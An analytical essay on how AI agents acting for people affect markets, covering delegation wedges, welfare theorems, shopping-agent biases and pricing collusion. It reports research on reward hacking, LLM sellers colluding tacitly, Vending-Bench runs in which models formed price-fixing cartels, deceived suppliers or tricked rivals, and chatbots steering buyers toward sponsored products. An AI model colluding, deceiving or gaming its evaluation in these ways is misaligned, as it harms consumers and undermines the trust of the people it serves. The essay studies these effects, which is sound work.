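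The proof fails at step 2. At a price of 13/7, Ana's goods are worth 28.6 bottles, while 9 loaves and 9 bottles would cost 25.7. She could have afforded that bundle and would have preferred it to what she got, but her agent did not buy it. Delegation can also break step 6. If the AI agent running a firm pursues growth or a twelve-month target instead of profit, the firm may well pass up a more profitable plan.

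### Measuring the wedge

Perrier's April 2026 paper on autonomy and the first welfare theorem defines the delegation wedge as D = U − W, where U is the agent's objective and W is the principal's welfare, measured on the same scale. Each bundle the agent might choose has its own value of D. Ana's agent scores the bundle it bought at 10.6, but her welfare from it is 8.4, so the wedge is about 2.2. At the same prices, Ana would have chosen 7.7 loaves and 14.3 bottles, as Ben did. The agent scores that bundle at 8.7, but it is worth 10.5 to her, so the wedge is about −1.8.

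These two wedges put a limit on Ana's loss. The agent must score the bundle it bought at least as highly as the one she would have chosen. Writing each score as W + D and rearranging gives

W(best) − W(bought) ≤ D(bought) − D(best).

Ana's loss at these prices is 2.1, and the limit is just under 4. Perrier also derives a cruder limit, which is twice the largest wedge on any bundle within Ana's budget. The inequality implies that a wedge is harmful only if it varies from bundle to bundle. An agent that overrated every bundle by five points would still choose what Ana would.

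For a chain of delegates, Perrier divides the wedge into increments. The first is the first delegate's objective minus the principal's welfare, and each later one is a delegate's objective minus its predecessor's. Every intermediate objective is added once and subtracted once, so the increments sum exactly to the last delegate's wedge. Suppose Ana's weight on bread is 0.5 and three successive delegates use 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A supervisor who compared each delegate only with the one before would see differences of 0.1 and miss the 0.3 gap between Ana and the last delegate.

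This makes Scott Alexander's worry about a hundred layers of delegation more precise. Departures can cancel out, since a later delegate may happen to correct an earlier one. A hundred departures of equal size typically add up to about ten times a single departure if their directions are random, but to a hundred times if they all go in the same direction. Long chains are therefore most dangerous when every layer has the same bias, such as towards whatever is easiest to measure.

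### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why such wedges are hard to avoid. Economists long ago gave up assuming that a principal can write a complete contract, one that settles what the agent should do in every situation. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to think of some situations, find others too much work to write down, and leave out things that a court could not check. An AI agent's reward function, which scores its possible actions, is incomplete for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

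Human contracts work anyway because the agent fills the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel guilty. A robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems consult outside norms and institutions as the worker does. Language models can recognize obvious gaps like this one far better than the robots of 2018 could, so the gaps that matter now are probably subtler, such as whether a pension saver would mind losing her local hospital.

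In economics, a simple way to fix the incentives of some human agents is to sell them the business, so that they bear the full results of their decisions. The equivalent for an AI agent, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is to give it the true human utility function, but nobody knows how to write that down. A more practical lesson comes from jobs in which some parts are harder to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by test results, they spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, weakening the reward for the measurable part of an AI agent's task can sometimes improve its overall performance.

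*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* is "mostly a conceptual framework", as *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) puts it, but others have since built models on the same idea. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the exact conditions under which an agent that optimises an incomplete objective without limit makes its principal's utility arbitrarily low. It also shows that the principal can do better by updating the objective over time.

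*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities when the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered ones. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers one of them. If the agent gives equal weight to the principal's goal and its own score, it splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50. Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but their proof assumes that the agent cares at least somewhat about its score. An agent that cared only about the principal's goal would split its effort evenly.

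They also argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of what could go wrong. They count possible failures but don't show how much each one matters, and most pairs may be harmless. Still, an agent with access to a bank account, a shopping site and a calendar can go wrong in ways that tests of each tool alone would miss.

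### Wrong bundles and wrong prices

Hadfield and Koh separate two kinds of harm from agents that misjudge what people want. First, at given prices, the agent buys the wrong bundle, as a person might by mistake. Second, many wrong purchases change the prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. In the example, bread became expensive although neither Ana nor Ben valued it more than wine. Any grower who saw that price would have wrongly concluded that people wanted more bread.

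According to Hadfield and Koh, prices stay informative if the market is so large that each consumer has little effect on prices, and if the agents' mistakes are independent of each other and average to zero. If Ana were one of a million traders and the others had faithful agents, the price would stay at about one bottle a loaf. Her agent would end up with 16 loaves and 4 bottles, and her utility would fall to 8, lower than in the two-person market, where the rising price of bread limited how much the agent bought.

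The first kind of harm can remain even if both conditions hold. Suppose there are a million people like Ana, and half of their agents put 0.8 on bread while the other half put 0.2. The mistakes cancel out, so the price is exactly right, at one bottle a loaf. But everyone ends up with 16 of one good and 4 of the other, which gives them a utility of 8 instead of 10, and an economist couldn't detect this loss from prices alone.

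If every agent puts 0.8 on bread, the price rises to 4 bottles a loaf. Nobody loses at first, because all the agents want to buy bread and none wants to sell, so everyone keeps their 10 loaves and 10 bottles. The lasting loss comes when the shared mistake changes what the economy produces. Suppose growers can switch land from wine to bread, giving up one bottle for each extra loaf. They will keep switching until the price falls back to one bottle a loaf. Each person then has 16 loaves and 4 bottles, and a utility of 8.

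Independence is the more doubtful of the two conditions. Many agents run on copies of the same few models, and Hadfield and Koh note that copies may make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this on 50 forecasting questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the standard formula, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5.

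Using models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could distort those figures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, because many models get the same difficult questions wrong. The models' similarity therefore may not explain all of the overlap, but a shared mistake moves prices whatever its cause.

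These studies are limited evidence about markets because they tested forecasting rather than shopping, and GPT-4o is several generations old. Shopping agents also take instructions from different users, which should make their purchases more varied than their forecasts. But they could still err in the same direction, for example if a seller learns to manipulate them or if they favour certain marketplaces. Experiments on shopping agents test these possibilities more directly.

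Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which AI agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the agents' mistakes. This can happen where sellers have market power, because the market is already inefficient and the distortions can partly offset that inefficiency. Hadfield and Koh expect more trouble where AI is also part of production, and cite a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines that copy themselves drive human consumption to zero.

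### A version of the theorem for delegated markets

Perrier asks what would have to be true for the first welfare theorem to hold in an economy full of AI agents, and gives seven conditions:

1. Society has settled before trading begins whose welfare counts.
2. Every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
3. Every delegate either shares its principal's objective exactly or has a wedge that the market "internalises".
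4. Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or wants without paying for the effect or facing rules that govern it.
5. Buyers can verify what they are getting, including its origin, its quality and who is liable for it.
6. Nobody has market power, and everyone whose welfare counts ends up with the best bundle they can afford.
7. Some small change in what they buy would always please them more.

If all seven hold, the budget-cost proof works again, and the outcome is efficient in a sense that also counts people's rights and freedom from manipulation. It is efficient only compared with other outcomes under the same institutions, so different rules might still make everybody better off. The original theorem is the special case in which AI systems are all mere tools, rights are fixed and everything is verifiable.

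The theorem relies mostly on the third condition. Perrier counts a wedge as internalised if some cost, included in what the principal pays for, changes the agent's incentives so that everything it would now choose is also a best choice for the principal. This seems to assume the problem away. Charging the wedge itself would always work, because U − D = W. But anyone able to calculate D for every bundle would already know Ana's welfare, and could have given her agent the right objective.

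The condition can be easier to meet than that. Ana does best when she spends half her wealth on each good, whatever the prices. A heavy penalty for spending more than half on bread would lead her agent to the right bundle, even though it still overvalued bread. Somebody has to know that half is right and check the spending, but they don't need a full account of her welfare. That is realistic for a purchase of two familiar goods, but much harder for a pension fund, where no simple rule captures everything a saver wants over forty years.

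Perrier doesn't answer this objection directly, but presents the theorem as a diagnostic as well as a way of recovering the old result. Knowing which condition fails shows what needs repair, and for a delegate with the wrong objective Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of the reward model. Perrier's reply to a related objection, that these are all ordinary market failures, also helps. Perrier agrees that they are, but argues that AI makes them so much more common that whether the theorem applies now depends on assumptions economists used to leave unstated.

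This is a fair defence of the theorem as a checklist. The original theorem also assumes complete markets, which no economy has, and economists use it mainly to locate failures. But the objection still shows that Perrier's result is no reassurance. It gives no reason to expect competition to internalise the wedge or auditors to be able to measure it. It also doesn't show that an economy that fails the test is inefficient, as Perrier acknowledges. In the example where every agent overvalued bread and nobody could produce more of it, all the agents were unfaithful and the outcome was still efficient.

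### Redistribution when agents do the spending

Someone who accepts that markets are efficient but dislikes economy D can appeal to the second welfare theorem, under which a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first welfare theorem, chiefly that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that firms have no economies of scale. Governments also rarely know enough to redistribute without discouraging work or saving. Economists nevertheless value the theorem because it separates fairness from efficiency, so that a society can decide who gets what through politics and leave efficiency to markets.

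Unfaithful agents weaken that separation. In the large market where a loaf costs one bottle, Ana's goods are worth 20 bottles, and a faithful agent would use them to get her a utility of 10. Her biased agent needs 25 bottles' worth to get her the same utility. Giving her an extra 5 would compensate her, but her agent would waste a fifth of everything the state gave her. The effect of redistribution then depends on how good the recipients' agents are, and poorer people may well have worse ones.

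In a companion paper of June 2026, Perrier again gives seven conditions, this time for the second theorem to hold in an economy with AI systems too capable for institutions to keep up with. One adapts the original theorem's technical assumptions, and four resemble conditions for the first theorem: verification, a settled view of whose welfare counts, protection of rights, and limits on manipulation, with the last two now set out in more detail. Some rights are non-fungible, meaning that no quantity of goods can make up for losing them. If a fair outcome requires that people can refuse a medical treatment, for example, a government cannot achieve it with money alone and has to protect the right itself.

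The government announces its transfers and pays them before people spend the money. If an AI system manipulates people into wanting different things between payment and spending, the plan may fail even though every payment arrived. Suppose a government gave the nine poor people in economy D an equal share, and the former owner's agents then persuaded them to spend it on worthless subscriptions. Their purchases would match their new wants but would not produce the outcome the government had planned. Perrier exempts ordinary learning and any influence that the plan has anticipated or priced.

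The last two conditions are new. One concerns AI systems that can rewrite, copy or merge themselves. If such systems have welfare of their own, a plan made for a thousand of them may no longer make sense once there are a million. The other concerns AI systems that rank outcomes differently in different contexts, so somebody has to decide which ranking counts.

Perrier shows that the standard proof needs all seven conditions. Redistribution might still work without them, and a government might reach a fair outcome some other way. But when the conditions about rights, manipulation and verification fail, a government can no longer treat fairness and efficiency as separate tasks. To share the gains from AI, it would have to regulate the agents as well as redistribute money.

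## Buying: when AI agents choose what people consume

Ana's agent came with mistaken weights on bread and wine. Real shopping agents get their weights from training, the little that users tell them, and whatever sellers show them. Each of these sources can leave out some of what a person wants.

So far people have delegated much more of their product searching than their buying to AI. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 that day. Lack of trust is a likely reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Searching with AI is growing fast, with AI traffic to American retail sites up 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online*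 (2026). The orders that agents do place come from a small number of systems. Meta's agent, Muse, accounted for 53% of them, according to figures from the fraud-prevention company Forter reported in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

### From a want to a request

Suppose Leila asks an agent to find comfortable headphones for the train for less than £100. She wears glasses, so a tight pair would hurt, but she doesn't think to mention them. In a shop, she would try on three pairs and know within a minute which were comfortable. The agent can compare four hundred pairs, but it has to rely on its own estimate of what she would like.

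*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models this trade-off between a wide search and an accurate one. Its main example is dating, but it also applies the model to hiring and buying a house. Each person is a point in k-dimensional space, with one dimension for each trait. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, candidates are spread evenly through it, and closer candidates are better matches. She can meet a few candidates in person and pick the closest, or she can use a platform where an AI clone represents each person, including her. Each clone reproduces the person's traits with a random error in each, and the platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to hers.

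Liang proves that meeting some finite number of people always beats searching the platform, even if the platform can search without limit. Two clones may match perfectly even when the people they represent match poorly, and adding candidates doesn't remove that error. The number of meetings needed is 17 with a single trait and a typical error of 0.05, but falls to two with enough traits. In her simulation, which used larger errors, meeting two people beat searching 10,000 clones once there were about 150 traits.

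The second result shows that the vast search is almost worthless in this setting, not that two meetings produce a good match. In a space with many dimensions, nearly everyone is about equally far away. The expected distance to one random candidate is k/(k+1), and choosing the better of two shortens it by k/((2k+1)(k+1)). With 150 traits, the expected distance is 0.993 for one candidate and 0.990 for the better of two, so meeting a second person hardly helps either.

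By then, the clone's errors are also large compared with the differences between people. The ball stays the same size as traits are added, so with 150 traits people differ by only about 0.08 on a typical one, while the clone's error on each is about 0.22. Liang shows that for any fixed number of traits, the platform's best match can be made arbitrarily close by making the clones accurate enough. She also says that the result matters only if people care about many traits that can't be predicted from a few others. That may be true of a house or a therapist, but the choice of headphones probably depends on five or six things, and an agent that asked Leila about glasses would know most of them.

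Another of Liang's results may matter more for ordinary shopping. If the platform has better data on one group of candidates than on another, it picks from that group more often, even though the two groups are equally good. By analogy, a new manufacturer with few reviews could lose to an established one whose headphones are no better.

### How agents rank what they find

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what drives an agent's choice from a list of products. The agent sees eight products and buys one. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags at random, so any change in what the agent bought must have come from the change in the listing. The 2025 version of the study covers almost 4,000 choices by each of three models.

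The table shows how often an agent buys a product after one change, if it would otherwise buy that product 10% of the time. The rows for price and reviews are calculated from the study's estimated coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
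| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Like a sensible shopper, all three models are more likely to choose products with low prices and good reviews, and less likely to choose advertised ones. Their sensitivity to price is also close to what researchers have estimated for human shoppers. The size of their response to the shop's own badge is harder to defend. A seller given the badge could charge between 65% and 138% more and sell as often as before. A real badge may indicate quality, but this one was assigned at random.

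Agents are also swayed by a product's position on the page, which is not a good reason to choose it. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset only a 17% increase. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

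Agents also tended to concentrate their purchases on a few products and never buy some of the others. The products they favored depended on the model, and an update could drastically change market shares. A headphone maker could lose much of its business when an AI company replaced a model, even if none of its customers had changed their minds.

### A comparison with people

Human shoppers have biases too, so it is useful to compare agents with people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two similar products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. In some trials they added a sentence to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same pairs.

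The figures below are percentage points added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers". Some of their results are clear failures, such as GPT-4.1 Nano choosing whichever product it saw first almost every time. But strong reactions are not always mistakes. If two kettles cost the same and one has a better rating, a careful buyer with no other information would pick the better-rated one every time and score 100 on this measure. The human figures are also uncertain, because only the added sentence had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. The thirty people who clicked through fifty pairs may have followed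 their own tastes or not looked very carefully.

The agents' handling of stated preferences is better evidence of a problem. The researchers told some agents, for example, that the user was on a tight budget or highly valued expert recommendations. The agents then acted as if little else mattered. An agent whose user valued experts bought whatever carried an expert's endorsement and mostly stopped looking at price and ratings. Most people who say they value expert advice still want those considered. If Leila's agent took "comfortable" in the same way, it might buy her a very soft pair with terrible sound.

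Newer models still show at least some of these effects. Besbes and colleagues later ran their shop with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that sponsorship tags made agents less likely to choose a product, that the shop's badge made them more likely to, and that the effect of position differed between models. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people do, and position affected their final choice mainly when the model was set to reason less. This suggests that position bias depends partly on how much computing someone is willing to pay for. AI companies have since released stronger models than those Besbes and colleagues name, and the effects may be smaller in them.

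### Sellers adapt

Sellers have long designed shops and packaging around human weaknesses, and they can now design around the weaknesses of agents too. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) describes agents as less susceptible to advertisements made for people, which fits their tendency to avoid products tagged as sponsored. Sellers will presumably shift their advertising money to methods that influence agents more effectively.

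Sellers could try to win over buying agents by rewriting their product descriptions. Besbes and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. This made no clear difference in three out of four cases. In the rest, the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover. The phone cover itself had not improved, though part of the gain may be legitimate because a clearer description can help a buyer.

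Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth in money. They gave a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across seven models, mostly older ones, six kinds of wording looked equally powerful at equal prices, winning at least 95% of choices, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. With the strongest, a seller could add about £21 to the price of £100 headphones and the model would still choose them half the time.

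One of the most valuable phrases was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", compared with a rival's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both mean the same thing, so a buyer who pays more for the first gets nothing for the extra money. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product could at least be informative if true.

Buecheler and colleagues also cite work on web pages written to make AI search assistants promote one seller and discredit its competitors. Each seller gains by doing this, but as more do it, the assistants recommend all the products less often. The sellers end up spending money on this competition without improving their products.

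### When a faithful agent still leaves people worse off

All of these losses come from an agent that misjudges its user or the goods. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows that shoppers can lose even when the AI knows exactly what they want. Its model has three products, of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform stocks two of them, and AI can also find the third elsewhere. People who compare two products themselves give too little weight to price or quality, whichever stands out less. If the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, they give too much weight to price.

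An AI assistant shows each shopper the two products that are best for her and lets her choose, whereas an AI agent picks the best one itself and she only approves the purchase.

An example with invented prices shows the trouble with the assistant. Suppose a shop offers Leila an excellent pair of headphones, worth £100 to her, for £45, or a basic pair, worth £20 to her, for £8. Price stands out to her, so she counts quality at half its value. The excellent pair then seems to be worth £5 more than its price, and the basic pair £2 more. She buys the excellent pair, which actually leaves her £55 better off.

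When the assistant is introduced, the excellent pair has come down to £42, and the assistant shows it next to a good pair, worth £80, that another shop sells for £30. Price stands out to her again, so the excellent pair seems to leave her £8 ahead and the good one £10. She buys the good one and is really £50 better off, which is £5 less than before the assistant, even though her old choice got cheaper and the assistant correctly ranked it first. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It affects only some shoppers, and when the platform stocks the best and worst products, consumers as a group gain from the assistant.

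An agent that chose for Leila would have bought the excellent pair, leaving her £58 better off. If prices stayed fixed, nobody in the model would lose by delegating. But sellers can raise their prices once they know an agent is choosing. Sellers find it hard to charge for quality when shoppers fixate on price, so that bias had been keeping prices down. The agent gives quality its full weight, so sellers can charge more for better products.

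The effect can be large. If three products have qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the platform stocks the best two, and shoppers halve the weight of the less noticeable attribute, the model's formulas imply that delegation raises the price of the best product by 95% and that of the middle one by 78%. Consumers' total gain from shopping falls by 5%, even though each now gets the best product available at the going prices. With other qualities or a different choice of stock, delegation can make consumers better off.

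This result is theoretical and assumes that goods cost nothing to make and that there are only three sellers. More competition would limit how far prices could rise. Still, the result shows that testing whether an agent ranks products correctly is not enough to tell whether people are better off using it.

### The case for a tireless shopper

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, makes a good case that agents will help buyers more than they harm them. In a note in Cowen's *The economics of agents* (2026), he argues that companies already have far more capacity to optimise than their customers do. They sell overpriced insurance at the end of a booking, when people are tired, and they profit from people who forget to cancel subscriptions. An agent could help buyers avoid both problems because it doesn't get tired or forget.

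Collison thinks the largest effect may be on quality. He asks what markets would look like if people spent at least ten hours researching every purchase. A company with a better product could count on buyers finding out about it, so improving products would be more profitable. He is less sure who would gain from the other effects. If everyone cancels on time, subscriptions may cost more for the people who always did. He also leaves open whether agents would send everybody to the same product or serve unusual tastes better than markets do now. The agents' purchases in Besbes and colleagues' shop suggest the former, though those agents knew nothing about their users' tastes.

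The evidence partly supports Collison. Agents search more widely than people and give less weight to advertising. But they favor highly rated products, and Cherep and colleagues note that ratings often track objective quality poorly. Ten hours of research helps only if the information is good, and sellers who can no longer exploit tired customers have more reason to corrupt that information. Collison expects data about quality to become more valuable.

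He also says much of his argument depends on agents being on the consumer's side, which he suspects will be the winning strategy for the companies that build them. Whether it is depends largely on who pays for the agent. If Leila pays a monthly fee, the company keeps her as a customer by saving her money, but a shop that provides the agent for free earns more when she buys more. Amazon has credited its shopping assistant, Rufus, with an estimated $10 billion rise in annualised sales, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The rise might mean that customers found more things they wanted, or that Rufus talked them into buying more.

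In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues tested how well an AI can steer buyers by having people choose an e-book with either a chatbot or an ordinary search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results from 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted the sponsored books got many more people to choose one than paid placement in search results did. Yet when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less willing to keep it.

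Perhaps the steering did little harm, since one e-book may be about as good as another. But the result casts some doubt on Collison's hope that loyal agents will win. Customers leave a disloyal agent only if they notice it has served them badly, and these buyers seemed about as content as the others. An agent's distrust of sponsored tags wouldn't help either, because a company that sells influence over its own agent can put the sponsorship in the agent's instructions, without a tag.

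### Whether demand still carries human wants

At the end of 2026, buying through AI agents still serves human interests, mainly because people approve nearly every order. If they stopped, their stated preferences would probably keep the most influence over what agents buy. Agents follow these preferences almost too strictly, which could strengthen the deliberate kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For example, someone who objects to fifty companies' labour practices could give an agent the list once and boycott all of them for years, which hardly anyone manages today.

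The unintended kind of influence is more fragile. When Leila tries on a tight pair and puts it back, she unintentionally gives the manufacturer information about comfort. An agent can't try the pair on, and knows about comfort only from what owners have written. Producers then learn about human experience mostly through reviews and returns, so demand will reflect that experience only as long as real owners write the reviews and sellers can't cheaply fake them.

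Feedback also works better for goods that people buy often. A household that gets bad coffee on Monday can correct its agent by Friday, and a supplier that depends on repeat orders will lose sales. But people learn little from buying one house or one pension. For these purchases, it matters more that the agent's maker earns nothing from the choice and that a person looks at the options before paying, as Liang's home buyers do.

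Loyal agents that run on similar models could still all make the same mistake, and even the best agent doesn't help someone who has lost their income.

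## Selling and bargaining: prices set between AI agents

Even the best buying agent can only choose among the prices that sellers offer. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a tax return from £100 to £40. If several accountants compete, one will lower her price to win business, the others will have to follow, and most of the £60 saving will go to customers. If nobody lowers the price, the £60 goes to the firms' owners. People who own no shares gain from cheaper production mainly through lower prices, so they depend on competition to pass the savings on. Competition would stop doing this if the agents that set prices learned to keep them high.

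High prices do two kinds of harm. They move money from buyers to sellers, and they prevent some sales that would have benefited both sides. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies pricing agents in a simulated market where four firms sell similar products. If the model's prices are read as pounds, each product costs £1 to make. When each firm sets the price that is best for itself given the others' prices, they all charge £1.33 and 98 out of 100 customers buy. A monopolist who owned all four firms would charge £2.05, and 76 would buy. By the model's formulas, the higher price leaves the 100 customers £66 worse off in total. The firms gain £48 of that, and the other £18 is the benefit lost from the 22 sales that no longer happen.

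Bargaining can go wrong in the same two ways. If one side has the better agent, that side gets more of the gain from a sale, but the total gain stays the same. If two agents fail to agree on a sale that would have helped both sides, the total gain shrinks.

### How prices rise without an agreement

At the monopoly price of £2.05, each of Lee's four firms makes £20 from every 100 customers, compared with £8 at the competitive price of £1.33. A firm that cut its price to £1.50 while the others stayed at £2.05 would make £34. But if the others then dropped to £1.33 for good, it would have to follow and would make only £8 a round. After three rounds it would have about £50 instead of £60. A firm that expects this response and cares about later rounds will therefore keep its price high, even if it has never communicated with its rivals. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law has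 trouble with it because it generally requires an agreement.

Software can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. Lee describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which two programs did this using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both raised their prices again. Researchers have found similar behaviour among simulated trading algorithms.

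Other researchers think that some of these results are artefacts. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), high prices come from software that estimates demand with a flawed model and picks the price that looks best. High prices alone therefore don't prove that algorithms are punishing each other. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended up near the competitive price. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to get there, which would take nearly seventy years for a shop that changed its price every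 hour.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017 onward. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Software that was just better at setting prices would presumably have helped a lone adopter too, so this looks more like tacit collusion, though we can't tell from margins what the programs had learned.

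### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn, but couldn't contact its rival. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the instructions included a repeated emphasis on long-run profit than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

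Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, its prices averaged 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

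These experiments gave both firms the same model, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how sharing a pretrained model can make collusion easier. Real competitors are less alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the differences, using sellers built on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% if one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% if one had less access to its rival's past prices. With five patient sellers it was 3%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

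Lee tested models from four companies, using the cheapest version of each with as little reasoning as possible. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%. DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted so high that it lost customers. Markets that mixed models were no less collusive overall, although the one with a model from each company was less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to raise the price for everyone, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they charged a few cents less.

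Variety among sellers is therefore an unreliable protection. There is also no safe number of rivals, since four sellers brought prices most of the way down in Keppo and colleagues' experiment but not in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets. Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm sets up its agent matters too. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high, even when the products were identical. Agents that worked from a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss these differences in setup.

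Agents that can write to each other sometimes collude openly. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 internal simulation runs. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a later contest between vending machines, in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games in which none of the three models colluded, although all of them deceived suppliers. Developers may be able to train their models not to collude, but an agent that refuses to join a cartel could still learn that price cuts lead to price wars.

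### Markets with agents on both sides

Price competition can also fail because of the buyers. A restaurant gains nothing by charging less if customers' agents never compare its offer with anyone else's. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of their offers. The customer's gain was the benefit of the order minus its price. The benefit was a fixed amount if the order met all the customer's requirements and zero otherwise.

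When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and they did even worse with more search results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

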